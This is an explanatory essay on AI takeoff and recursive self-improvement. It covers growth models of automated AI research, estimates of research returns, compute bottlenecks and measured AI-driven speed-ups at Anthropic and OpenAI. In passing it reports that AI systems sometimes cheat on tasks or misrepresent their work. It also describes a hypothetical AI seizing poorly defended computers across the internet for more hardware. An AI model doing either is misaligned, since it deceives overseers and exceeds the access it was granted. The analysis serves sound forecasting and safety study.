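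Conversely, AI might spread through the economy until world output had doubled in four years, and then a laboratory's new system might go from human level to far beyond it in two days. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's definition but fast by Bostrom's. A takeoff can also go undetected under an economic definition until it is over, if the AI spends its first months on research inside one company and sells nothing.

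### One project or the whole economy, and why

The three definitions leave different things open:

| | Speed | Shape | Place | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | Probably under a week, but two years would count | A sudden rise, with no exact curve | One project | Mainly self-improvement |
| Bostrom's fast takeoff | Minutes to days | Open | Open | Open |
| Christiano's fast takeoff | World output doubles in a year | No four-year doubling comes first | The world economy | Open |

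How fast AI advances is a separate question from whether the advance is concentrated in one place. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes a middle scenario, "intelligence combustion", which he attributes roughly to Hanson. No single AI matters much, but AI gradually takes over the work of the whole economy, until world output doubles every one to twelve months. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. This growth would be far faster than any in history, but Yudkowsky did not count it as a hard takeoff because the change would be spread out and people would have some chance to react. He and Hanson mainly disagreed about whether one project could pull ahead of everyone else.

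*Hard Takeoff* calls self-improvement the biggest factor in a hard takeoff but "nowhere near" the only one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five without the AI becoming any cleverer, and every later improvement would run on the larger hardware.

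He also suggested two causes that need no new hardware. Processors already ran at two billion steps a second, while neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, so whoever worked out how to use computers for thinking might get a sudden jump in speed. And since human brains are so similar to chimpanzee brains, a few final changes might turn a mediocre mind into a very powerful one. He thought any one of several such causes could be enough. *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, quotes his formula, which also allows for more than one cause. It sets the rate of improvement equal to the effort applied divided by how strongly the problem resists, so either more effort or an easier problem speeds up improvement.

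Readers in *Superintelligence 6* doubted that large unused resources would still be available. They argued that if hardware is cheap and useful, the builders of a human-level AI would presumably have bought it already, and that an AI able to read the whole internet would probably have read most of it on the way to human level. These doubts are stronger now, because developers train models on much of what people have written, and Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. A new system is unlikely to find 10,000 times more hardware that nobody has thought to use. It could still make a smaller gain, because the machines that trained it can run many copies of it once training ends.

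### What counts as self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds that researchers use "self-improvement" for very different things. Under the paper's own broad definition, a system improves itself when it helps produce a better version of itself or of its outputs. An evaluator, such as a proof checker, a set of software tests, another model or a person, determines what counts as better. By this definition, a chatbot that rereads its draft and fixes a mistake is improving itself, even though the improvement doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

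Chen and colleagues therefore divide the field in two. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator and tends to stabilize. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, with no fixed external standard. Nearly all the surveyed papers study the bounded kind. In most of them, an automatic signal guides the improvement, and people check the results and decide what to use. The survey can't show private work at the leading laboratories, where anything more advanced is most likely to be found.

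For a takeoff, changing the machinery matters more than changing the criteria. An AI that becomes better at designing AI could judge each new design by the same tests for a long time. It would need new criteria only when its designs began getting full marks, because the tests could no longer show which design was better. Either people or the AI would then have to write harder tests. If the AI wrote them, nobody outside the loop would be checking that they still measured anything useful.

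Genewein and colleagues sort recursive improvement by what improves, and compare each kind with a way in which humans became more capable:

- **Better designs and code.** This includes network architectures, training methods and chips, and corresponds to genetic evolution. Humans can hardly change their own genes, but an AI has quick and precise access to its own code, so this kind could matter much more for AI than it has for people.
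- **Better accumulated data and tools.** Proofs, programs, simulators and notes save effort for whoever uses them next, as human culture does. Developers can also train the next model on them.
- **Better division of labour.** Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the group can spend what it saves on more members and further specialisation. Einstein couldn't have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food, even with every physics book available.

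The last kind is recursive only if the resources saved by each round of specialisation make the next round possible. Adding agents to a team is not enough, because enlarging it once gives a single gain, and a larger team takes more work to coordinate.

The "self" in self-improvement matters less than it sounds. As one commenter on *Hard Takeoff* put it, if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether it calls the new code "self". Genewein and colleagues also use the word only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. A takeoff requires that the improvement lasts and that whatever has improved produces the next improvement.

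### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber worked out the most exact version of a self-improving program in 2003, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program works on its task while another part searches for proofs about the program as a whole. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what it may assume about its environment, and a numerical measure of success. The program rewrites part of itself only after proving that making the change now will lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.

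The program must prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to search, which is a stricter rule than "change whatever helps". Suppose a rewrite would speed up the program by 5% but disable the proof search, which could otherwise be expected to find a much larger gain. Without a proof that the rewrite is better than waiting, the program doesn't make the change. The program may also rewrite the proof search itself, improving the process by which it improves, while its measure of success can stay the same. The Gödel machine therefore doesn't fit neatly on either side of the distinction that Chen and colleagues draw.

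Nobody has turned this design into a practical general AI. Genewein and colleagues attribute this to the machine's need for complete knowledge of itself and to the limits imposed by Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Some changes might therefore help the machine without any proof that they do, and it would never make them.

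A more practical problem is that most useful changes to AI can't be proved to be improvements. A programmer can prove that a new sorting routine always gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. But no known axioms imply that a neural network will give better legal advice after training on different data, so developers train it and test the result. AI systems can now write very long formal proofs, which removes some of the labour, but they still need an exact statement to prove. Genewein and colleagues see a more modest use for proof in letting agents safely repair critical parts of their own software.

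### From compilers to self-editing agents

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so they can compile themselves. Suppose engineers add a technique that makes compiled programs run twice as fast. They compile the new compiler with the old one, then use the result to compile the same source code again, which makes the compiler itself run twice as fast. Repeating the step produces exactly the same program, because the compiler's speed doesn't affect which instructions it produces, so the self-improvement stops after one useful round.

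One reader in *Superintelligence 6* suggested that a good enough optimiser could start an explosion by optimising its own source code. Becoming faster would help an optimiser that searches for better programs within a time limit. But if each extra instruction multiplies the number of possible programs by ten, doubling the speed only lets it search programs about a third of an instruction longer. This pattern underlies what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", in which returns shrink so quickly that reinvesting them soon adds almost nothing.

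Chips come closer to recursive improvement because engineers use computers to design the next generation. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam on Intel, where faster chips allowed better simulations and let design software take over more of the work. Naam argued that this loop had run for years without a hard takeoff. The example is good evidence that feedback alone doesn't cause an explosion, but weaker evidence about a loop in which machines do all the design. Doubling computing speed saves little more than a month on a 24-month design project if computing takes up 10% of the time, but a year if it takes up all of it. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much chip designers depended on the latest chips.

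AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has a much tighter loop. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses the network to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. As the program plays itself, the network learns to imitate the search and predict the results, which makes the next search stronger. Genewein and colleagues class this as improvement through data, because each generation learns from games the previous one produced while the underlying design stays fixed. This recursive process took AlphaZero to superhuman play, but it is strictly bounded. The rules of the game decide who wins, and playing more chess does not teach the program to design a better learning method.

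AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, improves designs rather than data. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It has found faster methods of matrix multiplication, the main calculation in neural networks, and improvements to chip circuits. These discoveries can make a later model cheaper to train, and that model might then propose better changes. But this larger loop depends on people to adopt the discoveries and train the new model. Within a single run the evaluator stays fixed, and inventing an algorithm doesn't in itself make AlphaEvolve better at inventing others. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes the same limit across the field, where the procedure that improves AI systems hardly ever changes.

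An agent that rewrites its own code looks most like the seed AI that Yudkowsky described. Chen and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Such agents usually rewrite the harness, the software around the language model that contains its instructions, tools and memory. A better harness can make the agent better at programming, and therefore at the next rewrite, so the loop is recursive in a way that AlphaEvolve's isn't. The changes also last, but the language model stays the same, and most of the agent's ability comes from the model.

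A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* anticipated this in 2008. He expected the code of a real AI to be fairly small and already well optimised, and the mind to consist of a vast number of coefficients set by a learning process. Rewriting the code would then bring limited gains. To improve the coefficients, the agent has to train a new model, which takes data, hardware and time as well as programming skill. Some systems have begun to change both their code and their coefficients. *MetaRSI / RSI2* cites SIA, which updates its harness and its model's weights together, reportedly with better results than changing the harness alone.

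## The argument that automated AI research would speed itself up

Whether Good's intelligence explosion happens depends on how much each improvement to a machine helps with the next one, which Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Economists have since expressed these returns as a number that researchers can try to estimate. Good assumed a machine more intelligent than any person, but the economists' version of the argument needs only AI systems that can do the work of AI researchers. These systems would improve AI, and the better AI would form a larger and faster research workforce, which would improve AI again.

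In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software, by which they mean data, algorithms, code and working methods. Improved software can be put back to use almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to manufacture.

Chan and colleagues also estimate the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be ten times too high or too low. It assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need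 about as much computing power to run as current systems do.

Chan and colleagues argue that many more researchers could plausibly speed up AI progress a lot, since progress would probably slow dramatically if laboratories had only a tenth of their current researchers. But the two cases may not be symmetrical, because a laboratory that lost nine in ten of its researchers would leave many of its chips idle, while one with ten times as many researchers might not have enough chips for them all.

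### When the loop speeds up

The usual equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe technology in whole economies. Let S be the quality of AI software, L the amount of research labour and c a constant:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they make less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder each improvement makes the next. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good is twice as hard to improve by a given percentage.

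With a fixed human staff, L stays constant and growth slows as S rises. But under full automation, the researchers are copies of the software. Suppose S measures how efficiently the software uses computing power. Doubling S then lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so L is proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

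This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort, meaning the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. At r = 1.5, doubling the input makes software 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many researchers, which is more than enough for the next doubling of input. At r = 0.8, software becomes only 1.7 times as efficient, and each round falls further short of the next doubling.

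The table shows the difference for β = 0.5 if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% as long | 31 months | 37 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 60 months | 120 months |
| 0.8 | 7% longer | 84 months | 251 months |

At r = 1.5, the doubling times add up to about 38 months, however many doublings there are. Software can't keep doubling forever, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. A takeoff depends on how far software improves before that happens. Even at r = 0.8, where progress gradually fades, software improves a thousandfold in seven years.

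The assumption that labour grows in proportion to S is easiest to defend when better software only means more copies. If the improvement is in training instead, the same chips produce a more capable researcher, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the standard equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which seems wrong. The same mistake could also make the equation underestimate the speed-up, because a more capable AI might be worth far more than the extra copies it replaces.

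### Where the estimates of r come from

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They studied computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each field, they compared the number of papers published each year, as a measure of research input, with estimates of how quickly the software became more efficient. If the number of papers doubled twice while the software's efficiency doubled three times, for example, r would be about 1.5. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9.

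Tadepalli compares these figures with other published estimates, including one from a study of chess programs by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho and one from a study of computer vision by Davidson and Houlden. Tadepalli's own estimate uses the cost of running AI, which determines how many automated researchers a laboratory can afford. The efficiency of running AI doubled about 1.33 times a year while staff at leading laboratories doubled about 1.24 times a year, so r is 1.07.

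| Estimate by | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

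Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values above and below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the same equation and calls the evidence inconclusive, but recommends preparing for that possibility.

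Ho and Whitfill have doubts about the data. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are used in today's language models but owe much to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

They therefore tried a second measure, OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, computing power 3.7-fold and software efficiency threefold. If computing power counts for two thirds of the input, which is roughly its share of research spending, r is about 0.96. This is half the paper-based estimate for language models, and the difference comes only from the choice of research measure.

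Estimates of r could also be too high or too low for other reasons. Chan and colleagues note that the estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have needed the additional chips. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace for training efficiency. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today. This holds only if AI research is fully automated, r stays at this level and nothing else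 slows progress.

The 17-month figure depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas economists usually assume, as Tadepalli does, that λ is at most 1. With the same r but λ = 1, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months. With λ = 0.5, it takes about 44 months, and software has to become about 15 million times as efficient along the way, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation. Software efficiency could easily reach a physical limit before then. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but a low λ could make the acceleration too slow to matter.

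### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad also cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

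This is good evidence that β is greater than zero, but r can still be well above 1. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period, while the eighteenfold increase in research effort amounts to just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of capacity. The effort included spending on equipment, which a loop that improves only software wouldn't have, so r for labour alone would be lower. If better chips had automatically supplied the additional researchers, chip progress would have accelerated despite the field's well-known diminishing returns.

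Thorstad's own definition is consistent with this reply. He notes that diminishing research productivity describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research AI systems could supply. The growth equation allows for both falling productivity and a growing supply of research.

Yudkowsky argued from evolution that brains don't seem to have become drastically harder to improve, because going from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens did not take ten times as long as going from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is also only indirect evidence about AI, because natural selection doesn't use up easy improvements in the same way as a team of engineers.

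Thorstad's other point, which is harder to answer, is that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence. He takes it to require growth that keeps accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth often accelerates for a while and then stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and found that the population would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

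Estimates of r from past data can't rule out the same ending for AI. But a hard takeoff needs much less growth than the hypothesis Thorstad argues against. If progress ran at ten times its current pace for one year and then stopped accelerating, society would still have only that year to deal with a decade's worth of new AI.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers usually have to train a model to test an idea about AI. According to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The argument assumes a fixed number of chips, so millions of new researchers would have to share the computing available for experiments.

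Ho and Whitfill show how much this could reduce r, using a simple model in which research output is proportional to labour^(1/3) × computing power^(2/3). In this model, a thousand times as many researchers with the same chips would do only ten times as much research. The r that matters for the loop falls to a third, so an estimate of 1.9 becomes about 0.6, and all their estimates are below 1.

Additional researchers always help in this model. If researchers and chips complement each other more strongly, research output has a ceiling even with unlimited researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives one such formula, in which unlimited superintelligent labour speeds up software progress at most about thirtyfold. A laboratory at that ceiling would make a year's progress in 12 days. It couldn't sustain that pace, because ideas would keep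 getting harder to find while research output stayed the same. But a few months of it would be a hard takeoff by most definitions.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If laboratories switch heavily to computing when it becomes cheaper relative to salaries, computing and researchers can replace each other fairly well; if the proportions barely change, laboratories probably need both. The two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Chan and colleagues read the data as suggesting that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

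The main dispute is therefore over how large an experiment has to be. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 700-fold. If researchers could learn what they need from models of that quality, the same chips could now run about 700 times as many experiments, and better software would relieve the shortage by itself. But if a useful experiment needs 1% of the computation of the largest training run, the computation used for that run is enough for only a hundred experiments, however good the software becomes, because developers use the efficiency gains to train a better large model.

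There is some evidence for each possibility. Researchers already use very small models to make useful predictions about large ones. However, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so small experiments alone would have understated its value. Automated researchers might get better at such predictions, or find improvements that need no experiments.

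The number of chips can also grow, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. This can strengthen the loop. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, so those loops would contribute less to a takeoff that lasts months.

### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of work and AI can do 90 of them. Even if the AI were infinitely fast, people would still need ten hours for the rest, so the project would go only ten times as fast. Economists call this the Baumol effect, in which the tasks that improve most slowly come to determine the overall pace.

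Tadepalli builds the effect into the growth model and finds that it adds a second condition for an explosion. Efficiency must improve fast enough, meaning that r exceeds 1, and the share of research that only people can do must also shrink fast enough. Tadepalli measures the second condition by how many times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, which must also exceed 1. In the example above, cutting the human share from ten hours to five would double the ceiling from ten times the original speed to twenty. In the long run, the weaker of the two returns determines the outcome. If AI takes over more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are only spread over more work.

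The share of research that AI can do is hard to observe, so Tadepalli estimates it from the length of tasks AI can complete. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by the hours a skilled person needs to do it, and finds the length at which AI succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did half of all research, one doubling would reduce their share to 20%, a second to 8% and a third to about 3%. Better software accounts for only about 46% of the growth in task length, so the human share would shrink more slowly if the number of chips were fixed.

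Even after that correction, the return on automation is 3.45, far above the threshold, while the return on efficiency is only 1.07. In simulations that varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Only the automation condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the need for chips to run experiments.

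In this model, people always keep some share of the work, so an explosion doesn't require complete automation. This addresses the objection, but it assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate. Choosing a promising research question may take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. If a few such short tasks remain hard to automate, AI could handle longer and longer projects without removing the bottleneck.

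Chan and colleagues write that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek reached a similar conclusion in a July 2026 paper on both hardware and software. Davidson and colleagues found that automating research in both areas fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, even with some tasks not yet automated. This is a theoretical result about how fast automation would have to be, and there is little evidence on which tasks will be automated last.

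Automation can also be uneven within AI research itself, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a short spurt instead of an explosion. Suppose a model's total cost comes equally from two processes, and AI is good at improving only one. Making that process free would only halve the total cost. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Early acceleration could therefore come from the easiest parts of the work and stop when they run out. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the whole loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

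### Training runs take months

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a new model can't be used until it is trained, and the longest training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the third doubling of software takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks. If every improvement required a new three-month run, software could improve that fast only if each new model brought several doublings at once.

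The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time and shows how it limits growth in capability. If every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most 16 in four years. Each adds a finite improvement, so capability is still finite at the end, no matter how quickly the improvements grow.

Ord proves that growth becomes infinite at a definite date (a singularity) only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up to infinity. Generations that each take half as long as the last meet the first condition. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also get shorter, but their total grows without limit. With that second pattern, even enormous improvements don't produce a singularity, as in Ord's example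 where each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level.

Many earlier models therefore made a singularity look too easy. In the standard equation, any growth that accelerates in percentage terms reaches infinity at a finite date. Once the loop takes time, growth can stay faster than exponential without ever doing so. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

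Ord thinks generation times will probably reach a floor. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, but they soon run out of improvements. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. He sketches a plausible explosion in several phases. Progress starts at today's human pace. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off as capability approaches some limit.

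A minimum time per generation would rule out a singularity but not a hard takeoff. If each generation took a month and doubled the efficiency of software, efficiency would still rise about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord similarly argues that running AI research ten times as fast would be dangerous, even if it never accelerated again.

Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could also avoid some of the waiting by continuing to improve an existing model with further training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability in a shorter run. Software that lets a finished model run on less compute can also increase the workforce without a new model. It's unclear how much any of these methods can achieve.

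Generation times also make an explosion harder to recognise. Ord points out that capability could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity, though the pattern might look like the start of a singularity. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at levels of capability that nobody has observed yet, so measurements over a limited period can't settle this. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule one out.

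### Work that nobody can score

An improvement loop needs a way to tell a better AI from a worse one. Human work supplied much of the training material for earlier models, but Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce good examples for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, developers have partly solved this problem by letting models learn from their own successful attempts. Ord suggests that performance may level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited computing power.

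Much of AI research can be checked by experiment. An automated researcher can change a training method, train a small model and see whether it learns faster. Chan and colleagues consider this one reason why AI research may be automated before most other work. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with jobs such as making a finished model run faster, which one quick test can check, and less with new network designs, which take more resources to test.

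Scores can also be wrong, since current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A few thousand people couldn't read the work of 20 million automated researchers, so they would have to rely on tests. If a new training method made models better at passing the tests but not at research, the next generation would inherit the mistake. Comparing each generation's actual discoveries with those of the previous one would catch some of these mistakes, but only after the laboratory had spent time and chips on them.

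Even with perfect tests for AI research, automating it might not produce general intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to accelerate. Ord similarly says the standard model describes an explosion in efficiency, or in labour, because it measures how much AI work the chips can do but not how intelligent each worker is. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

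How far the gains would spread depends on how much other work resembles AI research. Programming and much of mathematics have similar checks, so they would probably improve too. Biology often depends on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. An AI a thousand times cheaper to run could propose far more drugs, but finding out which ones worked might still take years.

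## How far AI systems improve AI today

AI companies already use AI for much of the work of improving AI. Most of the evidence on how much this helps comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure themselves, and from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in 2026. Estimates of the speed-up vary from 1.1 to 12 times, largely because they measure different things. An engineer might write code ten times faster but finish research projects only twice as fast. A laboratory of such engineers might improve its models less than twice as fast, because they would have to share the same chips.

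### Code, experiments and agents' working hours

Chan and colleagues, citing a June 2026 Anthropic report by Favaro and Clark, say that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Counting only approved code makes the figure more meaningful, because agents often write code that passes automatic checks but isn't good enough to use. In a test described in METR's *Notes*, maintainers of real software projects would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that had passed a benchmark's checks.

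However, AI's share of the code can be larger than its share of the work. If the easiest 80% of the lines used to take 40% of programmers' time, then AI has taken over 40% of the programming, and programming is only part of research. A second Anthropic report, by Favaro and Wright in September, measures AI's share of the work more directly. It estimates that the share of research and development work AI completed by itself, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This estimate depends on how Anthropic divides work into pieces and on what counts as high-level supervision. A person who chooses the question and throws away two of every three results might be supervising only at a high level, but would still be doing a crucial part of the research.

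OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents work. Before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation worked fewer hours in total than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives its agents, not how much the agents achieve, so three agents that each spend eight hours on the same repair and fail count as three days of work.

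OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power also grew a lot in that time, so agents are only one possible cause. Agents' success rates on tasks researchers gave them, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose from January to July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

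On this evidence, OpenAI believes it has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these figures, because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and experiments need chips.

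One episode suggests that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra models after finding preliminary evidence that they might have dangerous hacking abilities. The computing power allocated to training those models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers apparently had plenty of other experiments waiting, and increased work on other models made up for about 85% of the fall.

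### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research this represents, though not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR share the paper's conclusion. In the simplest version of the calculation, a researcher's output is code^0.5 × other work^0.5. The exponents are 0.5 because Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

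That formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking and writing. Suppose instead that research always needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers would have only twice as much time for other work, so they would need only twice as much code. Since Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much, either extra code is useful without a matching increase in other work, or much of it isn't useful.

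Kwa repeated the calculation for different assumptions about how well code can make up for other work:

| How well extra code makes up for other work | Speed-up in coding that would explain eight times the code | Share of time researchers now spend coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

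In the first row, researchers code extremely fast and spend most of the time they save on something else. In the last row, they spend almost all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code. The increase in research output hardly changes between the rows. Kwa settles on about 2.5 times, after considering that AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

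The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI, though the data came from only ten of them. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase is really about 4.4-fold, and researchers produce only about twice as much research as before. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool at METR that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Some people may use AI just because they enjoy it. In the same experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, and the AI was much weaker.

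On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.2 times instead of 2.8. In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a larger increase in their output, with a median of four times. But such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) objected to the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report.

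A laboratory's pace of research rises by less than its researchers' productivity, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With the same chips, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would multiply the pace by about 1.8, and doubling the pace would require making them 3.5 times as productive. The 1.8 figure is roughly consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still "well short" of doubling the company's pace of progress. Anthropic added that the speed-up was mostly in engineering and not in research judgement.

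### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

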